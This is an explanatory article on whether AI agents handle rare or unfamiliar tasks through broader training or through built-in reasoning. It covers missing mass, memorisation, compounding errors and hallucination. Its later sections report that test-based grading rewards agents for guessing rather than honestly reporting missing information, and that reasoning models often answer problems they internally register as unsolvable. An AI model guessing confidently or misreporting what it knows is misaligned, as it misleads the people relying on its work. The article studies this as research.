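# Rare Tasks and Learned Agents: Whether Training Is Enough or General Reasoning Must Be Built In

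## Learned policies, rare tasks and the question at issue

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a goal by taking actions and observing their results. Some steer vehicles or robots, some play games, and many now write and run software. Most rely on a neural network that developers trained on a finite collection of tasks. In use, an agent also encounters tasks that were rare or absent in training, and it may then fail or make something up. Researchers disagree about how to fix this. Some would train on more kinds of task, some would build a general method of reasoning into the system, and some expect broad training to produce such a method without anyone designing it.

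### Policies and how training shapes them

A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. It takes what the agent observes and returns an action or a probability for each available action. In the systems that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers, the policy usually consists of a neural network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A language model is also a policy. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes the text so far as the situation and the next token (a word or part of a word) as the action, with the model giving a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A coding agent writes its commands and programs this way, one token at a time.

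Developers fit the weights in three main ways. In imitation, they record what experts did and adjust the weights until the policy gives the experts' actions a high probability in the recorded situations. Next-word prediction applies the same idea to ordinary text and needs no separate labels, because the order of the text supplies the answers (*Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026). In reinforcement learning, the agent acts, the environment returns a reward, and training makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. Many projects combine methods. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Step-Level Transitions for LLM Agents* (2026) starts with expert demonstrations, because learning from reward alone tends to need too many trials, and then moves to reward.

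All three methods shape behaviour through the situations that occur in training. The *training distribution* is the kinds of task an agent trained on and how often each occurred. The weights of most deployed models stay fixed after training, so how such an agent handles a new task depends on those weights and on the information it receives while working.

### Example: a library absent from training

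A software library is a collection of ready-made functions that other programs can call. Many companies write private libraries that never appear in public code. Microsoft's *When the model has never seen your code* (2026), a guide for developers, uses the invented example of Contoso Identity, a library that lets a company's internal services prove their identity to one another by exchanging certificates. Much public code for the same purpose uses a different standard, OAuth, which works with access tokens. Suppose an engineer asks a coding agent to connect two services with Contoso Identity, and the agent's training included nothing about the library.

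The agent may write code that would suit a similar public library. It passes a client identifier and a scope, as in OAuth, when Contoso Identity needs two service names and a certificate location. The function names are right because they appear in the request or in nearby files, and the code looks plausible to anyone who does not know the library. Microsoft calls this the closest-match trap. It is a form of confabulation, a fluent and confident answer unsupported by any information the system has.

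In *NovelAPIBench*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) measured how often errors of this general kind occur. They collected 1,670 short programming tasks that a small coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, had failed in all three attempts without information about the function each task required. When the model tried again, still without that information, it chose the wrong function, invented one or bypassed the right one in 83.1% of the tasks. The high failure rate follows from how the researchers picked the tasks, but the type of failure is more informative, because malformed code and faulty surrounding logic were much less common than a wrong choice of function.

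The agent may instead read the documentation, guess how a session starts, write a short test and run it. In Microsoft's example, the first attempt fails with an error message that lists the three required fields and includes a note that the input looks like an OAuth configuration. The agent corrects its guess and tries again. This is *run-time inference*, which means working out an answer when the task arrives, by forming hypotheses, testing them or searching, rather than producing a stored response. The agent's weights do not change during this process. It uses material in its input, such as documentation and test results, and learning a task from such material is called *in-context learning*.

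Current models can do this with quite strange material. For *ExplorationBench* (2026), researchers at Fudan University, Tencent and Tsinghua University built a small programming language and gave ten AI systems a manual that was wrong in places. For instance, the command EMIT(100) prints 127, because the language silently alters every whole number. Each system ran test programs it chose over four rounds, then attempted 70 new tasks without access to the language. No run scored above 15.7% before exploring, and the best reached 89.0% afterwards. Systems given the same number of turns but no feedback scored between 0.5% and 11.0%, so longer deliberation did not replace the tests. The ability was also unreliable, as separate runs of one system with the same budget differed by up to 73.3 points.

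A model can have the facts it needs and still fail to use them. In *To See is Not to Master*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models exact specifications of every function needed for a task, and on one library the success rate of Llama 3.1 70B rose only from 35.9% to 44.2%. In one case, a smaller model passed raw data to a function whose specification required a converted array. These are older models, and the form of the documentation also matters. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, the success rate was 43.0% with names and parameters alone and 67.2% with usage examples alone.

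A working program is also weak evidence that an agent has learned a library. In *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?*, Orlanski, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that coding agents passed 86.4% of tests without a library, about as many as with one. Agents with a library often rewrote functions it already offered. Anyone testing for run-time inference therefore has to check that the agent used the unfamiliar part.

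### Long tail, coverage and out-of-distribution tasks

Requests to coding agents concentrate on a modest number of popular public libraries. There are also a great many private libraries, each important to one company and almost never requested elsewhere. Kinds of task that are individually rare but together make up a sizeable share of all tasks form a *long tail*. Training sets can have one too. *WebGym* (2026), a training environment for agents that operate websites, contains 292,092 training tasks on 127,645 sites. The top 20 sites supply about half the tasks, which leaves little more than one task per site for the rest. Its designers wanted this mixture of repetition on the common sites and variety from the others. However many kinds of task training includes, the next task may still be of a kind it never included. Statisticians call the probability of this the missing mass.

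*Coverage* is the extent to which training included a task, or examples close enough to it to learn from. The simplest way to measure it is to count examples. *Simulate to Generalize* (2026) reports what share of the available functions appeared in at least N successful training runs, for values of N from 1 to 50. By that count, Contoso Identity has no coverage. But much of what surrounds it is covered, because certificates and ordinary network connections appear throughout public code, so the engineer's task is only partly new.

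*Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025) gives a stricter definition that allows for such partial overlap. Two fragments of input count as equivalent if, in the training data, swapping them left the output the same in at least k contexts and never changed it. An input is covered if a chain of such swaps connects it to a training example. Suppose two sign-in functions behaved identically in every program that the training data included in both versions. A program that appeared in training only with the first function would then also be covered when it uses the second.

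The number k measures how strong the evidence is. When Chang and colleagues trained small networks on artificial tasks with 50 symbols, accuracy outside coverage stayed at chance, about one in 50, however long training ran. Inside coverage, the networks reached good accuracy sooner on inputs with a higher k. So a rare combination can belong to the training distribution and still have too little support for the network to handle it. The researchers had deliberately removed every other route to a correct answer, so the result shows the limit of pattern matching but not what else a large network may learn to do.

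Developers can extend coverage because it depends on the training data. Zhang and colleagues had models write practice programs for a private library, discarded those that failed automatic checks, and trained the models on the rest. Success rates rose by 13.5 to 31.7 percentage points.

A task is *out-of-distribution* if the training distribution gives it little or no probability. Whether a task is out-of-distribution therefore depends on the learner's training history. Contoso Identity is out-of-distribution for the agent, although engineers use it every day. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* that the answer can also differ between stages of one model's training. A coding instruction in an unusual format may resemble plenty of text from the first stage, when the model learned to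 predict words, but nothing from the later stage, when it learned to follow instructions. In that case, the model has the relevant knowledge but fails to do as asked.

### Rare, hard and unfamiliar tasks

Rare, hard and unfamiliar tasks are different, though discussions of agent failures often treat them as the same. A rare task seldom occurs. A hard task takes a lot of skill or work, even from someone who knows the field. An unfamiliar task is very different from the examples in training.

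| Request to the coding agent | Rare in training? | Hard for an expert? | Unlike the training examples? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort a list in Python | No | No | No |
| Use an obscure option of a popular library | Yes | No | No |
| Find a timing fault in a large web application | No | Yes | No |
| Open a session with Contoso Identity | Absent | No | In part |

Seedat, Imrie and van der Schaar (2024), in *Dissecting Sample Hardness*, found that researchers applied "hard" to mislabelled examples, outliers and unusual but valid cases, often without saying which they meant. The paper defines an unusual case as one with a small but nonzero probability under the distribution, and an outlier as one with zero probability. It may be worth collecting more of the unusual cases, but outliers may be errors that a developer should filter out.

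Agents can fail at otherwise easy problems when the setting is unfamiliar. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) gave six agents short exercises such as sorting whole numbers. In earlier tests, models had solved nearly all of the same exercises in Python. In Brainfuck, a deliberately minimal language that few people use, the share solved ranged from 5.0% for the weakest of the six agents to 98.8% for the strongest.

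### What "built in" and "training alone" can mean

*The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) defines an agent with the formula "Agent = Model + Harness". The *harness* is the software around the model. According to *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026), it determines what the model sees, which tools it may call, when checks run and when work stops.

A *built-in procedure* is a method of run-time inference that designers write into the system. It may be a fixed algorithm, such as a search that tries combinations of arguments for a Contoso Identity function until one works. It may also be a constraint on the network's architecture, such as a layout that makes the network apply the same operation repeatedly, or a script in the harness. *Run, Read Back, Refine* (2026), a paper on agents that operate chip-design software, includes such a script for poorly documented functions. An agent reads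 the documentation, lists the gaps, writes and runs test scripts, and updates a description of how each function behaves. It repeats these steps until a confidence score passes a threshold, a round adds nothing new or its budget runs out. *When Language Model Meets Private Library* (2022) used a simpler script, in which one model looked up likely functions in the documentation and a second wrote the code.

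A *learned procedure* is a method of run-time inference that a model acquires in its weights through training. A system produced by "training alone" can therefore still reason when a task arrives. In the tests by Sharma and colleagues, the model Claude Opus 4.6 first wrote a Brainfuck program by hand, and it failed. The model then wrote a Python program that generated a much longer Brainfuck program, which passed every test. The model came up with this method without any suggestion from the instructions, though the harness designers had provided an interpreter and a place to keep files.

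The two sources of a procedure can also combine. Giving weaker models a written description of the generator method helped little. With working helper code as well, Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from solving 12 of 80 Brainfuck problems to solving 64, while the smaller Haiku 4.5 went from 4 to 7.

### The three views

The *coverage view* is that agents do well on tasks that resemble their training and poorly on others, so developers should find or create examples of more kinds of task and train on those.

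The *built-in view* is that some tasks will always lie beyond what training has put into the weights, so designers should supply a general procedure for working out answers at run time. One example is the loop of diagnosis, action and checking that Wang and colleagues propose.

According to the *learned-procedure view*, sufficiently broad training produces a network that can investigate unfamiliar tasks by itself. Developers should therefore make training varied, give the agent tools, and let it learn how to reason.

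A company's training practice does not always show which view it holds. In the interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel asked Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, why companies build practice environments for individual products such as Slack if agents can learn on the fly. Amodei answered that the aim is to gather varied data from which a model will generalise, not to cover each specific skill. A developer who did want to cover each skill could build the same environments.

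The views part on several points of fact:

- how much of the long tail remains after any affordable amount of training, and how quickly more data reduces it
- whether a network trained on many cases comes to compute the rule behind them or stores the cases and their near neighbours
- whether practice on many kinds of task improves performance on new kinds
- whether an agent can detect that a task is unfamiliar, and so start to investigate instead of answering with the closest match
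- whether a designed procedure still adds anything as models improve, and whether it works outside the field its designers had in mind.

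## How much of a long tail a finite training set leaves out

More training can deal with rare tasks only if it reduces the missing mass, the chance that the next task is of an unseen kind. How fast the missing mass falls depends on how quickly frequency drops from the most common kinds of task to the rarest, and on whether a learner has to see each kind separately in training.

### How missing mass shrinks with more data

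Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, worked out the rate for a very simple learner. The learner stores every training example, repeats the stored answer when the same kind of case comes up again, and has no answer for a kind it has not met. Its error rate therefore equals the missing mass.

Let p(k) be the probability that a task is of kind k. The chance that n independent examples all miss kind k is (1 − p(k))^n, which is close to e^(−n·p(k)) when p(k) is small. The expected missing mass is the sum of p(k)·(1 − p(k))^n over all kinds. A kind with probability 10/n almost certainly appears in the training set, while a kind with probability 1/(10n) is absent about 90% of the time. So the boundary between mostly seen and mostly unseen kinds is a probability of about 1/n.

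Now suppose that the kinds follow a power law, with p(k) = C·k^(−a) for the k-th most common kind. The exponent a has to be above 1, because otherwise the probabilities of an endless list would add up to infinity. The rate then follows in three steps:

1. The boundary is at the rank K where C·K^(−a) = 1/n, so K grows in proportion to n^(1/a).
2. The kinds beyond rank K have a total probability of about C·K^(1−a)/(a − 1), which is proportional to K^(−(a−1)).
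3. Putting the first result into the second gives a missing mass proportional to n^(−(a−1)/a).

To halve the missing mass, a developer must multiply the data by 2^(a/(a−1)). The last two columns below use Hutter's formula for the constant in front of the power law.

| Exponent a | Data needed to halve the missing mass | Missing mass after a million examples | After a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 times | 0.09% | 0.003% |
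| 1.5 | 8 times | 1.1% | 0.11% |
| 1.1 | about 2,000 times | 34% | 18% |

Using a hundred times as much data cuts the missing mass by 90% when the exponent a is 2, but by only about a third when a is 1.1. *Effective Frontiers* (2026) describes larger training runs as pushing a frontier deeper into the tail, and notes that rare patterns keep a significant share of the total probability as the exponent approaches 1.

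Word frequencies in ordinary text have an exponent close to 1. When Hutter applied the simple learner to the first 20,469 words of a book, more than half of the distinct words occurred only once. The error followed a power law reasonably well at first and later fell faster, because the text contained a finite number of words. Real tails are finite, as *Scaling laws in complex component systems as consequences of heterogeneous sampling* (2026) also points out for distributions that look like power laws over a wide range. The figures for a billion examples therefore hold only if the tail of tasks extends that far.

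In another respect, the formula overestimates real systems, because Hutter's learner remembers everything it has seen. A neural network may not retain a task that appeared only a few times in training, and *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) argues that larger models do better partly because they learn such tasks where smaller models fail to.

### Estimating the missing mass from a sample

Developers seldom know the exponent, but they can estimate the missing mass without it. The *Good–Turing estimate* is the number of kinds that occur exactly once in a sample, divided by the sample size. If a log of a million requests contains 40,000 kinds that occur once, about 4% of new requests will be of a kind not in the log.

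The statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and gave most of the credit to Alan Turing, who had developed it while working to break the Enigma code. According to *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025), Turing had a simple justification for it, but Good later forgot the details. *Forking* (2026) sets out an identity that gives a short proof. A kind with probability p occurs exactly once in n + 1 draws with probability (n + 1)·p·(1 − p)^n. Dividing by n + 1 leaves p·(1 − p)^n, that kind's expected contribution to the missing mass after n draws. Informally, if a request removed at random from the log was the only one of its kind, the remaining log contains no requests of that kind.

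In a large sample, chance has little effect on the missing mass. A guarantee by McAllester and Ortiz, restated in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), implies that for a million independent requests, the missing mass is very likely to be within about 0.2 percentage points of its expected value. The 2025 paper uses the estimate to connect facts that appear once in training with false answers. The estimate also works for the distributions at issue here, since *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (2018) reports that it converges on the true value when the tail follows a power law.

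Developers can also use the estimate to work out how quickly more data would help. Suppose a random eighth of the log gives an estimate of 8% and the whole log gives 4%. Eight times the data has halved the missing mass, which corresponds to a = 1.5. The next halving would take a log of about eight million requests.

The result depends on what counts as one kind of request. "Connect two services" may be a single common kind or thousands of kinds, one for each library. Dividing requests more finely produces more kinds that occur only once, which raises the estimate. The 4% also isn't a count of the unseen kinds. Statisticians estimate that number with extended versions of the method. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) uses one to estimate how many theorems a language model knows but has not yet produced, based on how many it has produced only once or twice.

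### Feldman's theory of what to do with single examples

Many of the kinds of example in a training set appear there only once. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman (2019) tried to explain why successful neural networks fit such examples almost perfectly, including ones that look like errors. In standard theory, this is a fault because a learner that fits every unusual example may also fit noise.

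In Feldman's model, each class is a mixture of subpopulations. Pictures of birds, for example, include many species, each photographed from different angles and against different backgrounds. A few subpopulations are common and a great many are rare, and the learner has no advance information about which are which. If something appears only once in a training set of n examples, it may come from a subpopulation with a frequency of around 1/n, so that learning its label will help with future cases, or it may be an outlier that will almost never recur, so that learning its label gains nothing. One example is not enough to tell which. In a long-tailed distribution, the subpopulations with frequencies near 1/n together make up a substantial share of all cases, so a learner has to fit all the single examples, including the useless ones, to get close to the lowest possible error.

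Feldman's theorem gives a lower bound on the error a learner adds by failing to fit single examples, meaning training examples that are the only ones from their subpopulation. The learner's error exceeds the best achievable error by at least τ times the number of single examples it gets wrong, where τ is the average true frequency of a subpopulation, given that it appeared exactly once in the training set. In Feldman's numerical example, there are 50,000 subpopulations with frequencies proportional to 1/k, and n = 50,000 training examples. About 17% of the examples are single, and τ is about 0.47/n. A learner that fails to fit them ends up about seven percentage points above the best achievable error, which is about 15% if there are ten equally common labels. By the Good–Turing estimate, if 17% of the examples are single, about 17% of new cases belong to unseen subpopulations. A guess among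 ten labels is wrong nine times out of ten, which gives the 15%.

The error added by failing to fit rare cases depends on the length of the tail. *Long-Tail Theory under Gaussian Mixtures* (Bolatov, Tezekbayev and colleagues, 2023) compared a simple classifier that cannot fit a rare subgroup with one that can, using a subgroup modelled on negative film reviews full of positive phrases. The simple classifier's error rate was higher by at least about half the subgroup's share of its class, and the gap closed as the subgroup became rarer.

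Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on image classifiers. They trained thousands of networks, each on a random 70% of the data. A picture's memorisation score was the share of networks trained on it that classified it correctly, minus the share of the other networks that did. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, about 32% of the training pictures scored at least 0.3. Removing these pictures lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, whereas removing the same number at random lowered it by about 2.6.

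The theory also predicts that memorising a particular training picture will help a model classify particular test pictures. Feldman and Zhang found 1,641 such pairs of training and test pictures on ImageNet. The pairs included 1,462 test pictures, or 2.92% of the test set, and 1,298 of these depended strongly on only one training picture. On CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, removing the influential training pictures lowered accuracy from 76.06% to 73.52%. Nearly all of the drop came from the test pictures in the pairs, on which accuracy fell from 72.14% to 45.38%.

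These results support the theory, though the effect on overall accuracy is modest. The strongest pairs were also almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series, which are a by-product of how the collections were made. More than 80% of the pairs were weaker, and most of those showed similar but separate scenes. The networks' 45.38% accuracy on these unusual pictures is far above the 1% expected from guessing among 100 classes, so the rest of the training set helped them a good deal.

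### Separate tasks or recombined parts

The power-law calculation assumes that examples of one kind of task don't help with another. Feldman's argument makes the weaker assumption that the other examples often fail to reveal the right answer. The amount of training needed to cover a long tail depends heavily on whether such assumptions are true.

Suppose a task has ten attributes with ten possible values each. For a coding request, the attributes might include the programming language, the type of database and the way users sign in. These hundred values can form ten billion combinations. If all combinations are equally common, a million examples cover at most 0.01% of them, and Hutter's learner will fail on practically every new task. A learner that can recombine values has only a hundred to learn, and each example contains ten of them.

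Abedsoltan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure*, turned this counting argument into a theorem. They considered tasks with T sequential steps and D possible operations at each step, which gives D^T possible tasks. A suitable learner needs only about D·ln(100·D·T) randomly chosen training tasks to identify a new task with at most a 2% chance of error. With D and T both equal to 10, that means about 92 training tasks for a family of ten billion. The number comes from the chance that the training set misses an operation at some step. Any one task leaves out a given operation at a given step with probability 0.9, so the chance that all 92 tasks leave it out is about 0.006%. The chance that any of the hundred combinations of operation and step is missing is below 1%.

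The theorem has demanding conditions. The learner must have enough data on each training task to work out every step, and the data must show the result of each step. The learner also needs worked examples of the new task to find out which operations it uses, which is a form of run-time inference. It needs at least 23 examples in this case, and more if the operations are hard to tell apart. Every operation must also be equally likely to appear at every step. When Abedsoltan and colleagues kept one value out of one position during training, a network's accuracy on tasks with that value in that position was 45.6%, no better than chance. Accuracy was 96.2% when the training tasks lacked only a certain pair of values.

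In a long tail, the parts themselves may be rare. Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart (2025), in *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features*, studied artificial data built up by rules in several layers, with the frequencies of some rules following a power law. When networks had to classify this data, their error eventually fell at the same rate as in Hutter's model, n^(−(a−1)/a), after a long initial phase whose length depended on the layers. Recombination does not remove the slow decline in that setting, because some rules remain unseen. When networks instead had to predict the next token, as language models do, the layered structure determined the rate, and the frequencies of the rules affected only the details of the curve.

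Tasks with more parts are also more likely to include an unfamiliar one. If each of a task's ten parts has an independent 1% chance of being unfamiliar, almost 10% of such tasks contain at least one unfamiliar part.

However, a learner can also reuse rare parts. Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025), in *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, analysed a linear model, in which the answer is a weighted sum of the features present. Most examples contain at most one rare feature. Once the model has learned the weights of the common features, it can subtract their effect and recover the rare feature's weight from a single example. It can then handle two rare features together even if they never appeared together in training. Feldman's single examples are more useful to such a learner because each helps with many combinations. The proof covers only linear models, and in the paper's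 experiments with small neural networks, the ability depended on the architecture.

The three views of the remedy rest on different expectations about how much of the tail training can cover. If each kind of task needs its own examples and the exponent is close to 1, no practical training set will cover the tail, and the case for a built-in procedure is strong. If most rare tasks are new combinations of common parts, and networks learn the parts, then a moderate amount of varied training can cover much of the tail, as the coverage view requires. On the learned-procedure view, training can also teach a network to work out which parts a new task needs.

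Most real tasks probably mix familiar structure with arbitrary facts. Much of what surrounds Contoso Identity is familiar to a coding agent, but the library's designers chose the names of its required fields arbitrarily. The agent can't work these names out by recombining familiar parts, so it has to have seen them or look them up. The pessimistic calculation is about right for such facts, but it may be far too pessimistic for the structure around them.

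### Rare cases that do more harm, and tasks that did not exist before

Missing mass weights every request equally, but some failures do far more damage than others. Suppose unseen kinds make up 1% of requests, the agent fails on half of them and on 2% of the rest, and a failure on an unseen kind does a hundred times as much damage. Failures on unseen kinds then account for about 96% of the total harm but barely change an average score. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) argue in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* that current ways of evaluating language models obscure rare but consequential failures.

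The power law also changes if harm rises steadily with rarity. Suppose the damage from failing on the k-th most common kind grows as k^b. The harm from unseen kinds then falls as n^(−(a−1−b)/a), provided that b is less than a − 1. With a = 2 and b = 0.5, halving that harm takes 16 times the data instead of 4. If b is at least a − 1, the total harm in an endless tail is infinite, and no amount of data brings it down to an acceptable level. Rare cases are not always the dangerous ones, so a developer would have to find out how harm relates to rarity in a given field.

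The calculations also assume that the next task comes from the same distribution as the training examples, but new kinds of task keep appearing. Contoso may release a new version of its library with different fields, and other companies will write new libraries. If 2% of requests concern things that are newer than the training data, the missing mass cannot fall below 2%, however many older examples the developer collects. The Good–Turing estimate does not account for these requests, because it applies only to new requests drawn from the same distribution as the log. Fresher data lowers this minimum for a while. Recombination helps to the extent that new tasks consist of old parts. For the rest, an agent needs information that it can get only when the task arrives.

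## Why a policy answers wrongly instead of stopping

An agent that lacks the information for a task could stop and say so, ask for help, or look for what it needs, but agents often give a wrong answer instead. This has several causes, and fixing one may not fix the others.

### A policy always produces some output

A policy returns an action for any input it can read. Because a language model gives every token a probability, it always has a most likely continuation, however strange the request. It has no separate output for "none of these", so to stop, it has to write something like "I can't find any documentation for Contoso Identity". It will do so only if training made such sentences likely in such situations. Similarly, a robot stands still only if its policy outputs that command.

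When the input is unfamiliar, a policy's most likely output tends to follow a common pattern. Suppose 99 out of 100 programs in the training data that connect two services use OAuth. If the policy has learned nothing about the name Contoso Identity, it makes the fewest errors on the training data by writing OAuth code every time, but that code is wrong for the private library.

McCoy and colleagues predicted errors of this sort in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023). They argued that next-word prediction makes a model sensitive to how probable a text is, even when probability is irrelevant because the task has only one correct answer. They expected the answer's probability to matter more than the input's. One test used a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages when the answer was a probable sentence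 and 13% when it was improbable, although the procedure is the same. Models were also better at multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, than at a nearly identical calculation with no everyday use.

A later paper from the same group, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* (2024), tested o1, an early OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering. The model did much better than its predecessors, but it was still more accurate and needed fewer tokens when the answer was probable. An agent that can run code avoids the cipher problem by writing a short decoding program. The bias toward common patterns does more harm when no quick check exposes the error.

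### One mistake can lead to more

An agent's actions affect what it observes next. A driving policy trained on recordings of good drivers has few examples of driving near the edge of the road, because good drivers seldom go there. If it drifts to the edge, it is more likely to make another mistake. A coding agent has a similar problem when it calls a function that does not exist and then writes more code that depends on it.

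Ross and Bagnell worked out how bad this can get in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010). Let ε be the chance that an imitating policy makes a mistake at any one step in the situations an expert would reach, and let T be the number of steps. In the worst case, the policy gets every step wrong after its first mistake. The chance that it has made a mistake by step t is at most tε, so the expected number of wrong steps is at most ε(1 + 2 + … + T), which equals εT(T + 1)/2. Ross and Bagnell give the looser bound T²ε. Under either formula, doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the bound.

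The table gives the expected number of wrong steps for an error rate of 1%.

| Steps in the task | If the policy recovers at once | If it never recovers | Ross and Bagnell's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 2 | 4 |
| 100 | 1 | 37 | 100 |

Over 100 steps, a policy with a 1% chance of error at each step makes one wrong step on average if it recovers from each mistake, but about 37 if every step after the first mistake is also wrong. A policy learns little about recovery from recordings of experts because experts seldom need to recover.

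Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed a remedy called DAgger in 2011. The policy acts, an expert marks the right action for each situation it reached, and the developers retrain it on the old and new examples together. They repeat this several times, so that the training data includes situations the policy's own mistakes led to. If the policy can get back on course within u steps of a mistake, the expected number of wrong steps is at most about uTε, where T is the number of steps in the task and ε is the error rate per step in training. With u = 3 and ε = 0.01, that is about three wrong steps in 100. The number grows in proportion to the length of the task instead of its square.

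Reinforcement learning also exposes a policy to the results of its own actions. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), this is how the company's reasoning models learn to try different strategies and recognise their mistakes. Ross and Bagnell's worst case therefore poorly describes a current coding agent that reads error messages and tries again. But a policy learns to recover from the kinds of mistake it makes in training, and some mistakes produce no error message. A Contoso Identity call with a missing field fails immediately, but one that gives a service too much access may pass every test.

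### Why good predictors state false facts

A statistical argument explains why language models make some of the first mistakes that later compound. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), Kalai and Vempala showed that a model that predicts text well should produce some false statements, usually called *hallucinations*, even if every statement in its training text is true. The result concerns arbitrary facts, such as a stranger's birthday. It also assumes that the model is calibrated, which roughly means that it produces statements of each degree of probability as often as they occur in real text.

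Suppose that 20% of the statements about birthdays in the training text appear exactly once. By the Good–Turing estimate, about 20% of the birthday statements in further text will be new. A calibrated model matches this rate, so about 20% of the birthdays it states will also be absent from its training text. The training text doesn't show which date is right for these people, and only one of about 365 possible dates is. Nearly all of these statements will therefore be false, which makes the rate of false statements close to the share of facts that appeared once.

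The same goes for the field names in Contoso Identity. The argument doesn't apply to arithmetic, which follows rules, or to facts that training repeats many times. When a model makes things up about those, there must be another cause.

Kalai and three co-authors gave a broader argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. A model that writes text can also be used to judge whether statements are true, by counting a statement as true when the model gives it a probability above some threshold. A model that almost never wrote falsehoods would therefore have to be a good judge of what is true. If a learner can't tell true statements from false ones using its training data, it will write some false ones.

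This explains errors in a *base model*, which has only learned to predict text, but some systems can avoid them. For example, a program that answered a fixed list of questions and responded "I don't know" to everything else would never state a falsehood, although it would predict text very poorly.

### How grading rewards guesses

When developers train a base model further, they could teach it to abstain, or decline to give a definite answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that the usual grading discourages this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining.

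Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 out of 100 questions and has a 10% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. It will score about 64 if it always guesses and 60 if it abstains when it doesn't know. A developer who picks models by this score will therefore pick the one that guesses, even though it gives about 36 wrong answers.

The proposed remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the test and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, with abstention still worth zero. If a model's chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is

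p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t).

The expected score from answering is above zero when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t. Multiplying out gives p − pt > t − pt, which reduces to p > t, so answering raises the expected score only when confidence exceeds the threshold. For t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses three points. The guessing model's score falls to 64 − 108 = −44, while the model that abstains still scores 60.

Kalai and colleagues want the popular benchmarks to adopt this kind of scoring. They think adding a few hallucination benchmarks would do little while all the others continued to reward guesses. A coding agent rewarded only for passing tests has the same incentive to guess, because a guess sometimes passes, while truthfully reporting that the documentation is missing earns no reward.

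The rule works only if the model's confidence is accurate. A model that is 90% confident but right only 30% of the time will answer when t = 0.75 and lose an average of 1.8 points per question. Better scoring gives developers a reason to improve a model's confidence estimates, but the model still needs some internal basis for them.

### Internal signals of familiarity

Language models contain some of the information they would need to stop instead of answering wrongly. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) looked for this information with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that describes the activity inside a model as a combination of a few features, which are easier to interpret than the raw numbers. Some features were active when the model recognised the name of an athlete or a film, and others when it did not.

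Changing the strength of these features also changed the model's behavior. When the researchers artificially strengthened a feature for unknown names, the model refused questions it could otherwise answer. When they strengthened a feature for known names, it invented details about things it would otherwise have declined to discuss. Although the researchers trained the autoencoders on a base model, the features also controlled refusals in the chat version. Ferrando and colleagues concluded that chat training had probably repurposed an existing mechanism. If so, developers can train a model to decline questions without first training it to distinguish known names from unknown ones.

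Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In conversations with a user, a group of features that leads to "I can't answer" was active by default. Features for familiar names and known answers suppressed that group, which let the model respond. This could cause errors when a name was familiar but the requested fact was not. Asked for a paper by the well-known AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper he did not write, apparently because his name had switched off the default refusal.

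A request about a private library could cause the same error, because the words "service", "certificate" and "identity" are all familiar. Both studies are about names and facts, so they are weaker evidence about whether a model can recognise an unfamiliar kind of task, especially one that combines familiar parts in a new way.

A model can also detect that a problem is unsolvable and answer anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models had internal information about whether a problem could be solved, but often failed to act on it by abstaining from the unsolvable ones.

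### How often models abstain

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 leading models of the time on 20 sets of questions. These included questions with no known answer, questions based on false premises or outdated information, and requests that left out essential details. Larger models were hardly better than smaller ones at abstaining when they should. Additional training in reasoning made abstention worse by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, where that training was concentrated. A likely reason is that developers usually train reasoning on problems that have definite answers and reward only the right answer. A carefully written instruction to the model did raise the abstention rate.

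Many of these questions had no answer a model could find. But the documentation does answer an engineer's request about Contoso Identity, so an agent that can read it should not abstain immediately. The results therefore measure whether a model will stop, which is only part of handling an unfamiliar task well.

Newer models make fewer false statements. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the new model had a rate of 4.2% on the company's internal hallucination benchmark, compared with 12.2% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, the new model was a third as likely to misdescribe its capabilities and available tools. These rates can fall because a model knows more, looks up more or abstains more often, so they don't directly measure abstention.

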